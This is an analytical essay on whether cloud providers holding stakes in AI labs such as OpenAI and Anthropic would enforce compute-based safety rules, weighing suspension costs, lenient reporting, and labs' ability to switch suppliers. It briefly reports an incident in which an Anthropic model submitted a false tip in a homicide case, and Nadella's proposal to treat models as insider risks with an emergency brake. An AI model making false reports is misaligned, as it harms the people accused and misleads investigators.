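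By then, the model may already exist. A suspension can delay its release or the next training run, but it can't undo the training. So H is smaller than it was when Microsoft gave the warning, while Microsoft would still lose as much by suspending OpenAI. Much of the benefit to Microsoft of following through would be that labs believe its next warning, which matters only if Microsoft intends to carry out that one too.

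Enforcement also costs a provider more as the lab grows. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI started in 2019 with a headline investment of $1 billion, according to the law firm BCLP's *Where dependence sits*. Dropping OpenAI would have been a disappointment then, but now it would put hundreds of billions of dollars at risk. Investors tend to value a lab more highly as its models improve, so a provider with a stake has the most to lose from enforcement when the models are most capable, which is also when safety rules matter most.

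A lab can also break the rules in small steps to find out how much a provider will tolerate. Microsoft might suspend OpenAI for skipping every safety test, but it would be unlikely to give up $30 billion because the tests finished a week late. After excusing that delay, Microsoft would find it difficult to treat a two-week delay as a serious violation.

A large enough fine could change this, but only if the government is willing to impose it. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, calls the cloud companies and labs "too entangled to fail". Lee argues that if OpenAI's growth stalled, Azure would lose a major source of revenue, and the damage to Microsoft's share price would hurt index funds and retirement savings. Lee's concern is financial stability, but the same entanglement could make a regulator reluctant to fine Microsoft $329 billion.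 If Microsoft expects the regulator to back down, the prospect of a fine won't make Microsoft's own threat any more credible.

Lee probably overstates how fragile the system is, since Microsoft gets most of its revenue from other customers. But a regulator might not want to test whether the system is that fragile.

### Most of the harm falls on other people

So far the example has left out the harm that a suspension might prevent. Including it adds less to Microsoft's incentive to suspend than one might expect, because the company would bear only part of that harm.

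Suppose OpenAI's failure to run the tests adds a 2% chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $10 trillion and wipes out OpenAI's value. The expected harm to outsiders is $200 billion. Microsoft's expected loss on its stake is 2% of $312.5 billion, or about $6.3 billion. A suspension would remove the added risk but cost Microsoft $32.9 billion, so Microsoft does better financially by letting the training run continue.

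For society as a whole, a suspension is the better choice. The total cost is about $127 billion even if the whole fall in OpenAI's value counts as a loss, and some of that value would probably move to competitors. Users would also lose access to some services for a month, but this would reverse the result only if the inconvenience cost them more than $70 billion.

If Microsoft considered only its stake in OpenAI, it would suspend the company only if it put the chance of disaster above 10.5%. The threshold would be the same even if the disaster cost $100 trillion, because Microsoft can't lose more than its stake is worth. The prospect of lawsuits and damage to its other businesses would lower the threshold. But those losses are also limited, because Microsoft can't pay out more than it has, and the victims would bear the rest.

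Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to prevent disasters, but every other OpenAI shareholder has the same reason. If Microsoft acts to protect its stake, it will stop a training run roughly when OpenAI's other investors would want it stopped. An outside check is supposed to cover the cases in which the owners would rather take the risk.

Customers can supply some of the missing pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other businesses access to an AI model. Those businesses bear some of the cost when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the seller can profit by investing in safety. The paper finds that competition among the buyers generally increases this investment.

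That mechanism works best at preventing harm to paying customers. A bank will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its account holders. Someone who catches a virus that a terrorist designed with AI has no contract with OpenAI or Microsoft, and had no way to offer either company money for more testing. In the same model, audits and fines raise safety investment without public spending, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, so providers and labs would both have reason to lobby against them.

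### Failing to enforce without refusing to

A provider has several ways to ignore a violation without saying so, and most of them look like normal business.

A cloud provider can avoid finding out whether a lab has broken the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A provider that never analyses a lab's usage will seldom have such grounds. It can also cite its terms of service, since cloud companies generally don't open customers' data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the machines running. That policy wasn't invented for OpenAI, and it protects hospitals and banks as well as labs, but it gives a provider that would prefer not to know about violations a respectable reason for not looking.

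A cloud provider can read the rules narrowly. Suppose a law requires a report on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked Biden order. A lab uses 40,000 chips for 80 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the provider assumes the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the run comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and the provider must report it, but at 35% the total is 0.97 × 10²⁶, below the threshold. Both assumptions are reasonable. The provider could also count a long first stage of training and later fine-tuning as two separate runs, each below the threshold.

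The provider can also report late. For example, an engineer might notice a suspicious job in the third week of a 90-day run. If the legal department then takes a month to review it, the lab asks for three weeks to explain, and the provider sends follow-up questions, the regulator gets an accurate report a few days after the run ends.

Even prompt reporting can be expensive for a cloud provider that owns shares in the lab it reports. A provider with no stake loses nothing immediately when it reports a customer, although it may lose the customer later. If a report by Microsoft led to an investigation and a 2% fall in OpenAI's value, Microsoft's stake would lose $6.3 billion even if no chips were shut off.

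These failures are also harder to detect and prove than an outright refusal, which makes penalties less effective. If the chance of being caught for a missed suspension fell to 2%, the penalty needed in the Microsoft example would be $1.6 trillion, more than OpenAI is worth. Improving detection looks much more practical than raising the fine that far.

### Lenient to some labs and harsh to others

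The same provider might be quick to enforce a rule against a lab it doesn't own. Suppose a provider owns 25% of Lab A and none of Lab B, and each lab is worth $1.25 trillion and brings in the same rent as OpenAI. Suspending B for a month loses the provider $1.7 billion of margin. But if B's value falls by 10% and half of that value moves to A as customers switch, the provider's stake in A rises by $15.6 billion. The provider gains almost $14 billion overall, whereas it would lose $32.9 billion by punishing A for the same violation.

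Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, raises a similar concern about the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia sells scarce chips to many AI companies and owns shares in several, including OpenAI, so it could favour those companies over their rivals. Jing says there is no public evidence that it has done so, but argues that its duty to shareholders would require this favouritism. That overstates the duty, because American courts give directors a lot of freedom to decide what serves a company. Nvidia's directors could treat all customers alike, though favouring some could still be profitable.

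A big cloud company can have a stake in both a lab and its competitors. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which should weaken any wish to help one at the other's expense. Google owns a reported 14% of Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini, which it owns outright. Ignoring the cloud revenue it would lose, Google would gain from suspending Anthropic if more than about 14% of the value Anthropic lost went to Gemini. Nobody knows whether that much would, but the threshold is low given that the two companies' products do much the same work.

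A provider can also defend cutting off a rival more easily if it can cite a safety rule, and it may not need to cut the rival off completely. The labs already have similar power over companies that build on their models. Each major model developer has a policy that lets it disconnect competing app makers, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. *AI Neutrality* (2026) points to throttling, or slowing a customer's service, as a less detectable alternative. Similarly, a cloud provider could deliver a rival's new chips late and blame a safety review.

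Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX is the clearest current case of a lab renting from a competitor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI lab, xAI, in February 2026. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use this clause during a shortage to cancel the contract and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also faces a risk, since it would earn less if computing power became cheap.

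The clause may give SpaceX less power than Palihapitiya suggests, at least for now. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing shows neither side can give notice before January 2027 and puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. So a provider that competes with a lab and owns none of it can still depend too heavily on the lab's payments to want to suspend its service.

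## The case that providers would enforce despite the ties

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote on X that companies should run any advanced AI model as if it were already compromised. He argued that an authorised person should have an "emergency brake" to pause the model or shut it down mid-task. If he would apply this to the labs that rent Microsoft's chips, Microsoft may be more willing to enforce safety rules than its financial ties suggest.

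### What Nadella asked for

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella wants companies to treat frontier models as insider risks. Companies already check the identity of powerful insiders, limit their access and log their actions, and he wants them to do the same with models. His seven principles include that no model should check its own work and that companies should tell the people affected when a system fails. He also thinks the company that supplies a model shouldn't decide what the model is allowed to do.

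Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) links Nadella's post to a run of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide case. Nadella told companies not to rely on model makers' assurances. Microsoft's stakes in the two labs haven't kept him from criticising them. He had also criticised them in July, complaining that businesses give up private knowledge to make AI useful, on top of the money they pay for it, ITPro reported.

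But the company that uses a model controls the brake he describes. A bank could stop Claude from working on its accounts while Anthropic kept training the next Claude. None of the seven principles involves a cloud provider withholding chips from a lab. The advice also fits what Microsoft sells. On its July earnings call, Microsoft said customers had registered nearly 40 million AI agents with Agent 365, its product for controlling them, and that in its new system for running AI "every model is substitutable."

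The remarks are most relevant to Microsoft's role as a user and reseller of models. Microsoft could drop an unsafe OpenAI model from Copilot, or from its catalogue of more than 11,000 other models, and lose far less than it would by suspending OpenAI's account. OpenAI would lose some sales but keep its access to chips.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The promise covers each company's own models and doesn't require it to do anything about a lab that rents its machines.

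### Owners lose money in disasters too

A shareholder loses money if a disaster ruins the lab, so a stake can be a reason for caution. Let V be the lab's value, p the added chance that a violation makes the lab worthless, and D, as before, the fall in value that enforcement causes. By enforcing, a provider that owns a share s of the lab avoids an expected loss of s × p × V but loses s × D. A stake of any size therefore favours enforcement whenever p × V is larger than D.

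Suppose a violation by OpenAI adds a 2% chance that the company is ruined, and a one-month suspension removes that chance but lowers OpenAI's value by only 1%. Suspending OpenAI would cost Microsoft $3.1 billion on its stake and $1.7 billion of margin, but it would avoid an expected loss of $6.3 billion, so Microsoft would come out ahead. A provider with no stake would lose the same margin and, unless someone fined it for not suspending, avoid no loss, so in this case Microsoft's stake is what makes enforcement profitable.

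If a suspension lowers OpenAI's value by 10%, the provider's stake gives it a reason not to enforce. Nobody has yet seen how investors react to a suspension.

OpenAI's other shareholders have the same reason to avoid ruin, but they can't shut off the computers it runs on. If a lab's managers wanted to take more risk than its owners did, a cloud provider with a stake could stop them, while other investors could only object.

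Equity is a much weaker incentive to prevent harm that falls mostly on outsiders, since Microsoft can't lose more on its stake than the $312.5 billion it is worth. The stake gives Microsoft a decent reason to prevent a scandal that sends ChatGPT's customers elsewhere, but a poor reason to prevent a pandemic. If an accident destroys OpenAI and hurts nobody else, Microsoft bears 25% of the harm. If outsiders also lose $1.25 trillion, as much as OpenAI is worth, Microsoft's share drops to 12.5%. The share is 2.8% if outsiders lose $10 trillion and 0.3% if they lose $100 trillion.

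Microsoft has more to lose than its stake in OpenAI. Its own shares were worth about $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. If the $10 trillion disaster cut their value by a fifth, Microsoft's shareholders would lose $720 billion, or about 6% of the total harm. A 2% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $14.4 billion, which would justify a suspension that cost OpenAI 4% of its value but not one that cost it 10%.

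This argument assumes that Microsoft believes the 2% figure. A company that thought AI labs were likely to cause disasters presumably wouldn't invest $12 billion in one, so a lab's owners may be companies that rate the danger low.

### What a share in a lab buys

A cloud provider that owns part of a lab and wants it to be more careful would rather persuade the lab than suspend its service. The provider's ability to persuade depends on the rights that come with its shares, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry very few.

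The founders, employees and trustees who control Anthropic do not answer to Amazon or Google. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

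Amazon and Google will nonetheless own a lot of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Anthropic expects them to hold after it lists. Rijo reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which seems inconsistent with the 14.7% projection unless the cap covers only some of Amazon's shares. Fortune puts Google's contractual cap at 15%. Amazon's shares carry no votes while it holds them, but they generally become voting shares if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

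Microsoft's position at OpenAI is less clear. In its annual report, Microsoft warns that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the other parties to its alliances, in a passage that gives OpenAI as an example. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to be pessimistic. This one concerns whether Microsoft will get the commercial benefits it expects, so it is weak evidence about safety either way. In its accounts, Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which normally implies significant influence, but it has also concluded that it isn't the "primary beneficiary" of any such investment, a test that depends partly on the power to direct the other company's most important activities.

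Microsoft has influenced OpenAI before without a seat on its board. In November 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him, and within five days of his dismissal he had a deal to return. This is good evidence that Microsoft can influence OpenAI when it cares enough, but weak evidence that it would do so for safety, since it helped restore an executive whom the board had removed.

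Investors can also attach conditions to money they haven't paid yet. Rijo found terms in Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers that depend on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns. The visible conditions reward growth, but Anthropic has blacked out many details, including the revenue targets, so the agreements could also contain a safety condition. Google and Amazon were negotiating tens of billions of dollars of funding, and those talks were probably the best chance either will get to ask for one.

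### The trust of everyone else

Microsoft's cloud business takes in around $190 billion a year from customers other than frontier labs. Some of these customers are cautious organisations, such as NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, and HSBC, which has committed to 200,000 seats, according to Microsoft's July call. If such customers decided that Microsoft had knowingly let a dangerous training run continue, they might buy less from it.

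Besides buying less, governments can suspend or bar a contractor that doesn't meet their requirements, and they can end some agreements without giving a reason. Microsoft says they provide "substantial revenue". The company also warns that poor AI practices "by Microsoft or others" could cause incidents that make people less willing to accept AI, so it recognises that a lab's accident could hurt Microsoft's sales.

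Even modest damage could outweigh the cost of enforcement. A 1% fall in Microsoft's market value would cost its shareholders about $36 billion, more than the estimated $32.9 billion cost of suspending OpenAI for a month.

Microsoft suffered a serious loss of trust after hackers known as Storm-0558 broke into its customers' email in the summer of 2023. A US government review board later blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. Nadella (2024), in *Prioritizing security above all else*, told employees that "Microsoft runs on trust" and that security now came first. So an angry government customer can change the company's stated priorities. It is less clear whether Microsoft lost much business. Its cloud revenue grew 27% in fiscal 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether customers stayed because security improved or because moving something like a hospital's records to another cloud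 is difficult.

A lab's safety violation would also be a harder test of Microsoft's concern for its reputation than Storm-0558 was. That attack hit Microsoft's own customers, and they found out about it. If a lab skips a test for biological weapons risk, the people in danger are mostly not Microsoft's customers, and a bank that rents servers from Azure may never hear about it. Other customers might even prefer Microsoft not to act. A company whose software runs on OpenAI's models wants them to stay online, and every Azure customer has some reason to dislike a provider that cuts off customers. Auditors also need a good reputation with people other than the clients who pay them, and that hasn't always been enough to make them strict with those clients.

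### Stakes in competing labs

If Microsoft suspends OpenAI and some of OpenAI's customers switch to Claude, Microsoft would recover a very small part of its loss through its stake in Anthropic. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic two months after investors had valued the lab at $183 billion, so its stake is probably below 3%. If OpenAI lost $125 billion of value and half of that moved to Anthropic, Microsoft would lose $31.3 billion on OpenAI and gain less than $1.9 billion on Anthropic.

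Microsoft's own products are better protected against losing OpenAI's models. Microsoft says one of its in-house models matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. The number of Microsoft customers building with models from more than one developer has grown fivefold since the start of 2026. Losing OpenAI's models for a month would annoy Copilot's users but might not drive them away.

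Amazon's stakes are closer in size. The table below assumes that Amazon owns 5% of OpenAI (the real figure isn't public) and 14.7% of Anthropic, which Fortune valued at $965 billion in June. It also assumes that a suspended lab loses 10% of its value and that the other lab gains half of that amount. It leaves out cloud revenue.

| What happens | Amazon's OpenAI stake | Amazon's Anthropic stake | Net effect |
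|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon suspends OpenAI | −$6.3bn | +$9.2bn | +$2.9bn |
| Amazon suspends Anthropic | +$2.4bn | −$14.2bn | −$11.8bn |
| A rule slows both, and each loses 10% | −$6.3bn | −$14.2bn | −$20.4bn |

On these numbers, Amazon could profit from punishing OpenAI. It would still lose heavily by punishing Anthropic, though about a sixth less than if it owned no OpenAI shares. Google is better protected because it owns all of Gemini and would keep any business that moved to it.

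Holding stakes in several labs doesn't protect a provider when a rule slows every lab at once. Customers have no unaffected lab to switch to, so no value moves between labs, and a company with two stakes loses on both. Google would also lose on Gemini. This gap is serious because the most ambitious safety proposals would slow the whole industry. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A provider with shares in several labs might be fairly reliable at punishing one that cheats, but also have more reason than anyone to oppose a general slowdown.

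### Records cost less than suspensions

Most of the argument that providers wouldn't enforce safety rules concerns suspension, which is nearly the most expensive enforcement step they could take. Microsoft already meters OpenAI's usage for billing. Employing 50 people at $400,000 each to turn those records into regular reports for a regulator would cost $20 million a year, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of a one-month suspension.

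| Measure | Assumption | Cost to Microsoft | Penalty needed at a 50% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine usage reports | 50 staff | $20m a year | $40m |
| Refusing new capacity | Another customer takes the chips, OpenAI's value falls 1% | $3.1bn | $6bn |
| Reporting a suspected violation | OpenAI's value falls 2% | $6.3bn | $12.5bn |
| One-month suspension | OpenAI's value falls 10% | $32.9bn | $66bn |

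A regulator could plausibly impose the $40 million penalty in the first row. That would be a routine expense for Microsoft, which had set aside $553 million for legal liabilities of all kinds at the end of June. The penalty in the last row is more than twice the $28.9 billion that the US tax authority is seeking from Microsoft for 2004 to 2013, a claim Microsoft is still fighting.

Routine reports cost a provider little, partly because they contain no accusation. If a provider files one on every large customer each month, investors learn nothing bad from a report on OpenAI. If an employee instead has to write that OpenAI appears to have broken a rule, the cost to the provider rises to billions. A sensible rule would therefore require providers to report raw numbers on a fixed schedule and leave the regulator to draw conclusions. This seems to be the most convincing part of the case for providers,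 but it is limited, since usage figures can reveal an undeclared training run but not a missing safety test.

Refusing a lab new capacity may cost a provider less than it seems. Microsoft tells investors that it may change how it allocates capacity while machines are scarce, so it already has to decide which customers wait. Delaying a lab's capacity because the lab broke a safety rule would be a small change, and Microsoft might lose almost no rent because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

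Contracts can make enforcement profitable. Rijo reports that the interest rate on Broadcom's loans to Anthropic rises from 9% to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period". If all $42 billion carried the higher rate, Anthropic would owe about $1.7 billion more in the first year. A cloud contract could similarly raise the price of chips while a lab was breaking a safety rule. The provider would earn money by enforcing the rule, so the lab would have good reason to expect enforcement. But the lab would have to agree to the clause, and a rich lab might pay the surcharge and keep breaking the rule.

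### A legal duty gives the provider an excuse

A bank that freezes a suspicious payment can tell the customer that the law required it to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such constraints can strengthen a negotiator, because there is no point in pressing someone who isn't free to give in.

If the law required Microsoft to suspend a lab for a particular violation, OpenAI would have little to bargain over and a weak case for damages. It would also have less reason to move its business to Amazon in protest, because Amazon would have the same duty. Investors might see the suspension as a consequence of breaking the law rather than the end of a partnership. If regulators gave the order publicly, everyone would know whether Microsoft had obeyed. Suppose OpenAI made up the lost usage later and its value fell by 1%. A penalty of just over $3 billion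 would then be enough to make Microsoft comply, because it would be certain to face the penalty if it disobeyed.

Export controls already prohibit Microsoft from offering many of its products to certain entities in specified countries, however valuable those customers would be to Azure. Microsoft lists these controls among its legal risks.

The excuse works better the more precise the rule is. If the law requires providers to suspend any lab that hasn't filed its test results by a given date, there is nothing to discuss. If it requires them to take reasonable steps against unsafe customers, Microsoft has to decide what is reasonable, OpenAI knows that Microsoft has a choice, and the pressure to be lenient returns.

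Relying on this argument means conceding that providers need a law before they will act against their biggest customers. They may not want one. Microsoft lists government restrictions on developing and deploying advanced models among the measures that could raise its costs or limit its opportunities. The law would also have to bind every company that could rent a lab enough chips, or the lab would still have a reason to leave its provider.

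## Whether a lab could take its work to another provider

Until January 2025 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so a suspension by Microsoft would have stopped nearly everything OpenAI did. OpenAI now rents from at least seven companies. Microsoft could still enforce a rule on its own if OpenAI needed a year to replace Microsoft's machines, but if OpenAI could replace them within weeks, a suspension would cost Microsoft a lot of money and barely affect what OpenAI trains.

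### Where the labs get their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion in compute contracts signed by OpenAI. About 41% of that is with Oracle, 34% with Microsoft, 19% with Amazon and 6% with two smaller companies, CoreWeave and Cerebras. These shares are a better guide to the next several years than to today, since Oracle is still building much of the capacity it has promised.

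Anthropic's largest guaranteed commitments are minimums of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to figures from its amended prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Google minimum is well below the reported $200 billion.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Primary cloud partner | Azure capacity from November 2026 |
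| Amazon | Nvidia chips, and Trainium from 2027 | Primary training provider, over a million Trainium2 chips |
| Google | Capacity for running its services | TPUs, Google's own AI chips |
| Oracle | Largest contract, about $300bn | No known contract |
| CoreWeave | A principal supplier | A supplier since 2026 |
| SpaceX | No known contract | Nvidia chips, up to $120.5bn into 2029 |
| Smaller suppliers | Cerebras, TensorWave | Akamai, Nscale, Lambda |
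| Sites leased for its own use | 10-gigawatt campus | Anthropic Direct |

Both labs are still adding suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November to take 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

The last row of the table could matter most. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is five times the power all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025. Under a similar plan, Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A landlord can evict a tenant who doesn't pay, but it has much less reason than a cloud company to know what the tenant is training.

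### How OpenAI stopped depending on Azure

Microsoft and Amazon originally used their investments to keep the labs on their clouds. The Federal Trade Commission found that the money was in effect tied to spending on the investor's cloud, and OpenAI threatened antitrust action over the requirements, according to Jing.

Microsoft then gradually gave up control over which clouds OpenAI could use. In January 2025 it replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI had to offer it new work before going elsewhere. That summer OpenAI agreed to run services on Google's cloud. The October 2025 restructuring, which included OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, ended the right of first refusal. According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), Microsoft seemed ready to dispute OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon but took no legal action. In April it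 agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. By October OpenAI's models were on all three big American clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

In October 2025, Microsoft ended up with a much bigger customer that could more easily leave. That trade made sense for a company selling computing power, but it made Microsoft less useful as an enforcer of safety rules.

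### What slows a move

Money is probably not the main obstacle to switching providers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, while other suppliers charge $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. At those rates, a lab that needed 500 megawatts for three months would pay about $5 billion instead of $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and the company still had plenty of cash.

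Finding the machines is harder. The best recent evidence that a lab could move quickly is Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, which promised more than 300 megawatts within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But SpaceX had a whole data centre to spare because it had just moved its own training to a newer one. A lab can't count on a competitor having one to spare when its provider suspends it.

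The new provider's chips also have to suit the lab's software. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips won't run well on Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs without a lot of work. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, which nearly every cloud rents out, so it can change clouds without rewriting much code. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to chips from four makers. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. Anthropic could run Claude on other chips, but it would have to find enough of them to replace that capacity.

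Large training runs are harder still to move. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so they usually need to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 470,000 Nvidia H100s. Ten data centres with 47,000 spare H100s each would match its total computing power but wouldn't be a straightforward replacement. Even a single large site may be unsuitable if it mixes different types of chip, because when chips work in step, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rented from SpaceX, has such a mix, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses it for inference because the mix is inefficient for training.

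Moving data is a smaller problem. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which the lab could copy in about five minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. An archive of 100 petabytes of training data and records would take three months on the same connection, or nine days on one ten times faster. But the lab would already need a copy elsewhere, because it may not be able to download anything from a suspended account.

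### Paying for machines it can't use

Contracts can make leaving expensive. If Anthropic spends less than its contractual minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The Amazon minimum averages about $900 million a month, which Anthropic might owe during a suspension on top of the price of replacement chips.

Anthropic might also owe nothing, because it can end its contract with any of its three cloud providers if that provider commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. If Amazon suspended Anthropic without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic could argue that Amazon had breached the contract and try to get out of the whole $110 billion commitment. A clause that permits suspension for safety violations would therefore protect Amazon from damages and could also keep Anthropic paying.

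The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, so if Microsoft held back new machines as a punishment, Anthropic could spend the money with another provider. Much less is known about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of them.

### Training runs, users and future capacity

A provider that cuts off a running service harms the lab immediately. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's business customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A week offline could therefore reduce its sales for much longer. But inference is easier to move than training. The lab can split it among smaller sites, and some customers could reach the same model through another cloud's marketplace.

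Training, by contrast, is easier to pause than to move to another provider. A lab can save its progress, stop for a month and resume without users noticing, but it may wait a long time if it needs a new cluster of several hundred thousand chips.

A safety rule would usually target a training run, but a provider can be sure of stopping that run only if it hosts it. A lab with several suppliers can choose which work to give up when it loses one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If a lab with 2 gigawatts and the same split lost a provider supplying a third of its compute, it could keep serving every user and still have a third of its research capacity, or it could limit its users and keep all its research going. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab might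 well cancel experiments and finish the run the provider objected to.

Some contracts separate training from inference. OpenAI has committed to 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference and 2 gigawatts for training on one new generation of Nvidia systems, according to ABI Research. A provider that hosted only the training could suspend it without taking ChatGPT offline.

Refusing to provide future capacity is a milder step that gives the lab time to look elsewhere, but it can still seriously threaten a lab that is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. A lab growing at that pace would expect to have 73% more capacity in six months. If every supplier refused to expand for that long, the lab would end up with 58% of the capacity it had planned. If only one supplier refused, and it was due to provide a third of the new machines,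 the lab would have 86% of its planned capacity, even if it found no replacement.

### What the provider could do with the empty machines

The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* argued in early 2026 that Microsoft had more to lose from a split than OpenAI did, citing OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog. This seems wrong, at least in the short run, because Microsoft could survive without OpenAI, but OpenAI would struggle to replace Azure's machines in a few months.

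Microsoft could also rent the machines to someone else. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX had a reason to say so, because it was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, but current prices support the claim. A provider that rents out 100 megawatts on a five-year contract at $15 million per megawatt per year gets $1.5 billion a year. At CoreWeave's short-term price, the same machines would bring in $4 billion. So during a shortage, a provider might make more money for a while by losing a customer. Renting to someone else wouldn't work as well for a one-month suspension, or for a gigawatt, since that much spare capacity would push prices down.

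Amazon would have more trouble finding other customers for its Indiana campus. Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips in April 2026, and Amazon had deployed only about 1.4 million in total by early that year. Most other customers would have to adapt their software to Trainium first. OpenAI is the obvious replacement, but it isn't due to start using its Trainium capacity until 2027.

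Oracle may be in the weakest position. Its entire $300 billion in AIStockWire's count comes from OpenAI, and it has had to raise money to build the capacity, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler thinks the large clouds face little contract risk for now, but that companies that mainly rent out compute are more exposed if the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)). A lab refused by a bigger provider would probably turn to these companies, which are the least able financially to turn down its business.

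### One provider acting alone

Elon Musk has come closest to publicly threatening a lab with the loss of its chips. He wrote in May that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the contract contains such a right, and the software developer Simon Willison suspected that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Even without that right, SpaceX can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. Anthropic would then lose the machines before most of its conditional future capacity is due to arrive, but it would have three months to finish a training run or move it.

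In the earlier disaster example, suspending OpenAI would prevent $200 billion of expected harm. If there were an 80% chance that OpenAI would complete the run at Oracle or Amazon instead, the suspension would prevent only $40 billion. The value of OpenAI, and so of Microsoft's stake, would also fall by less, since investors would know OpenAI could move. But Microsoft would be more likely to lose OpenAI's future business.

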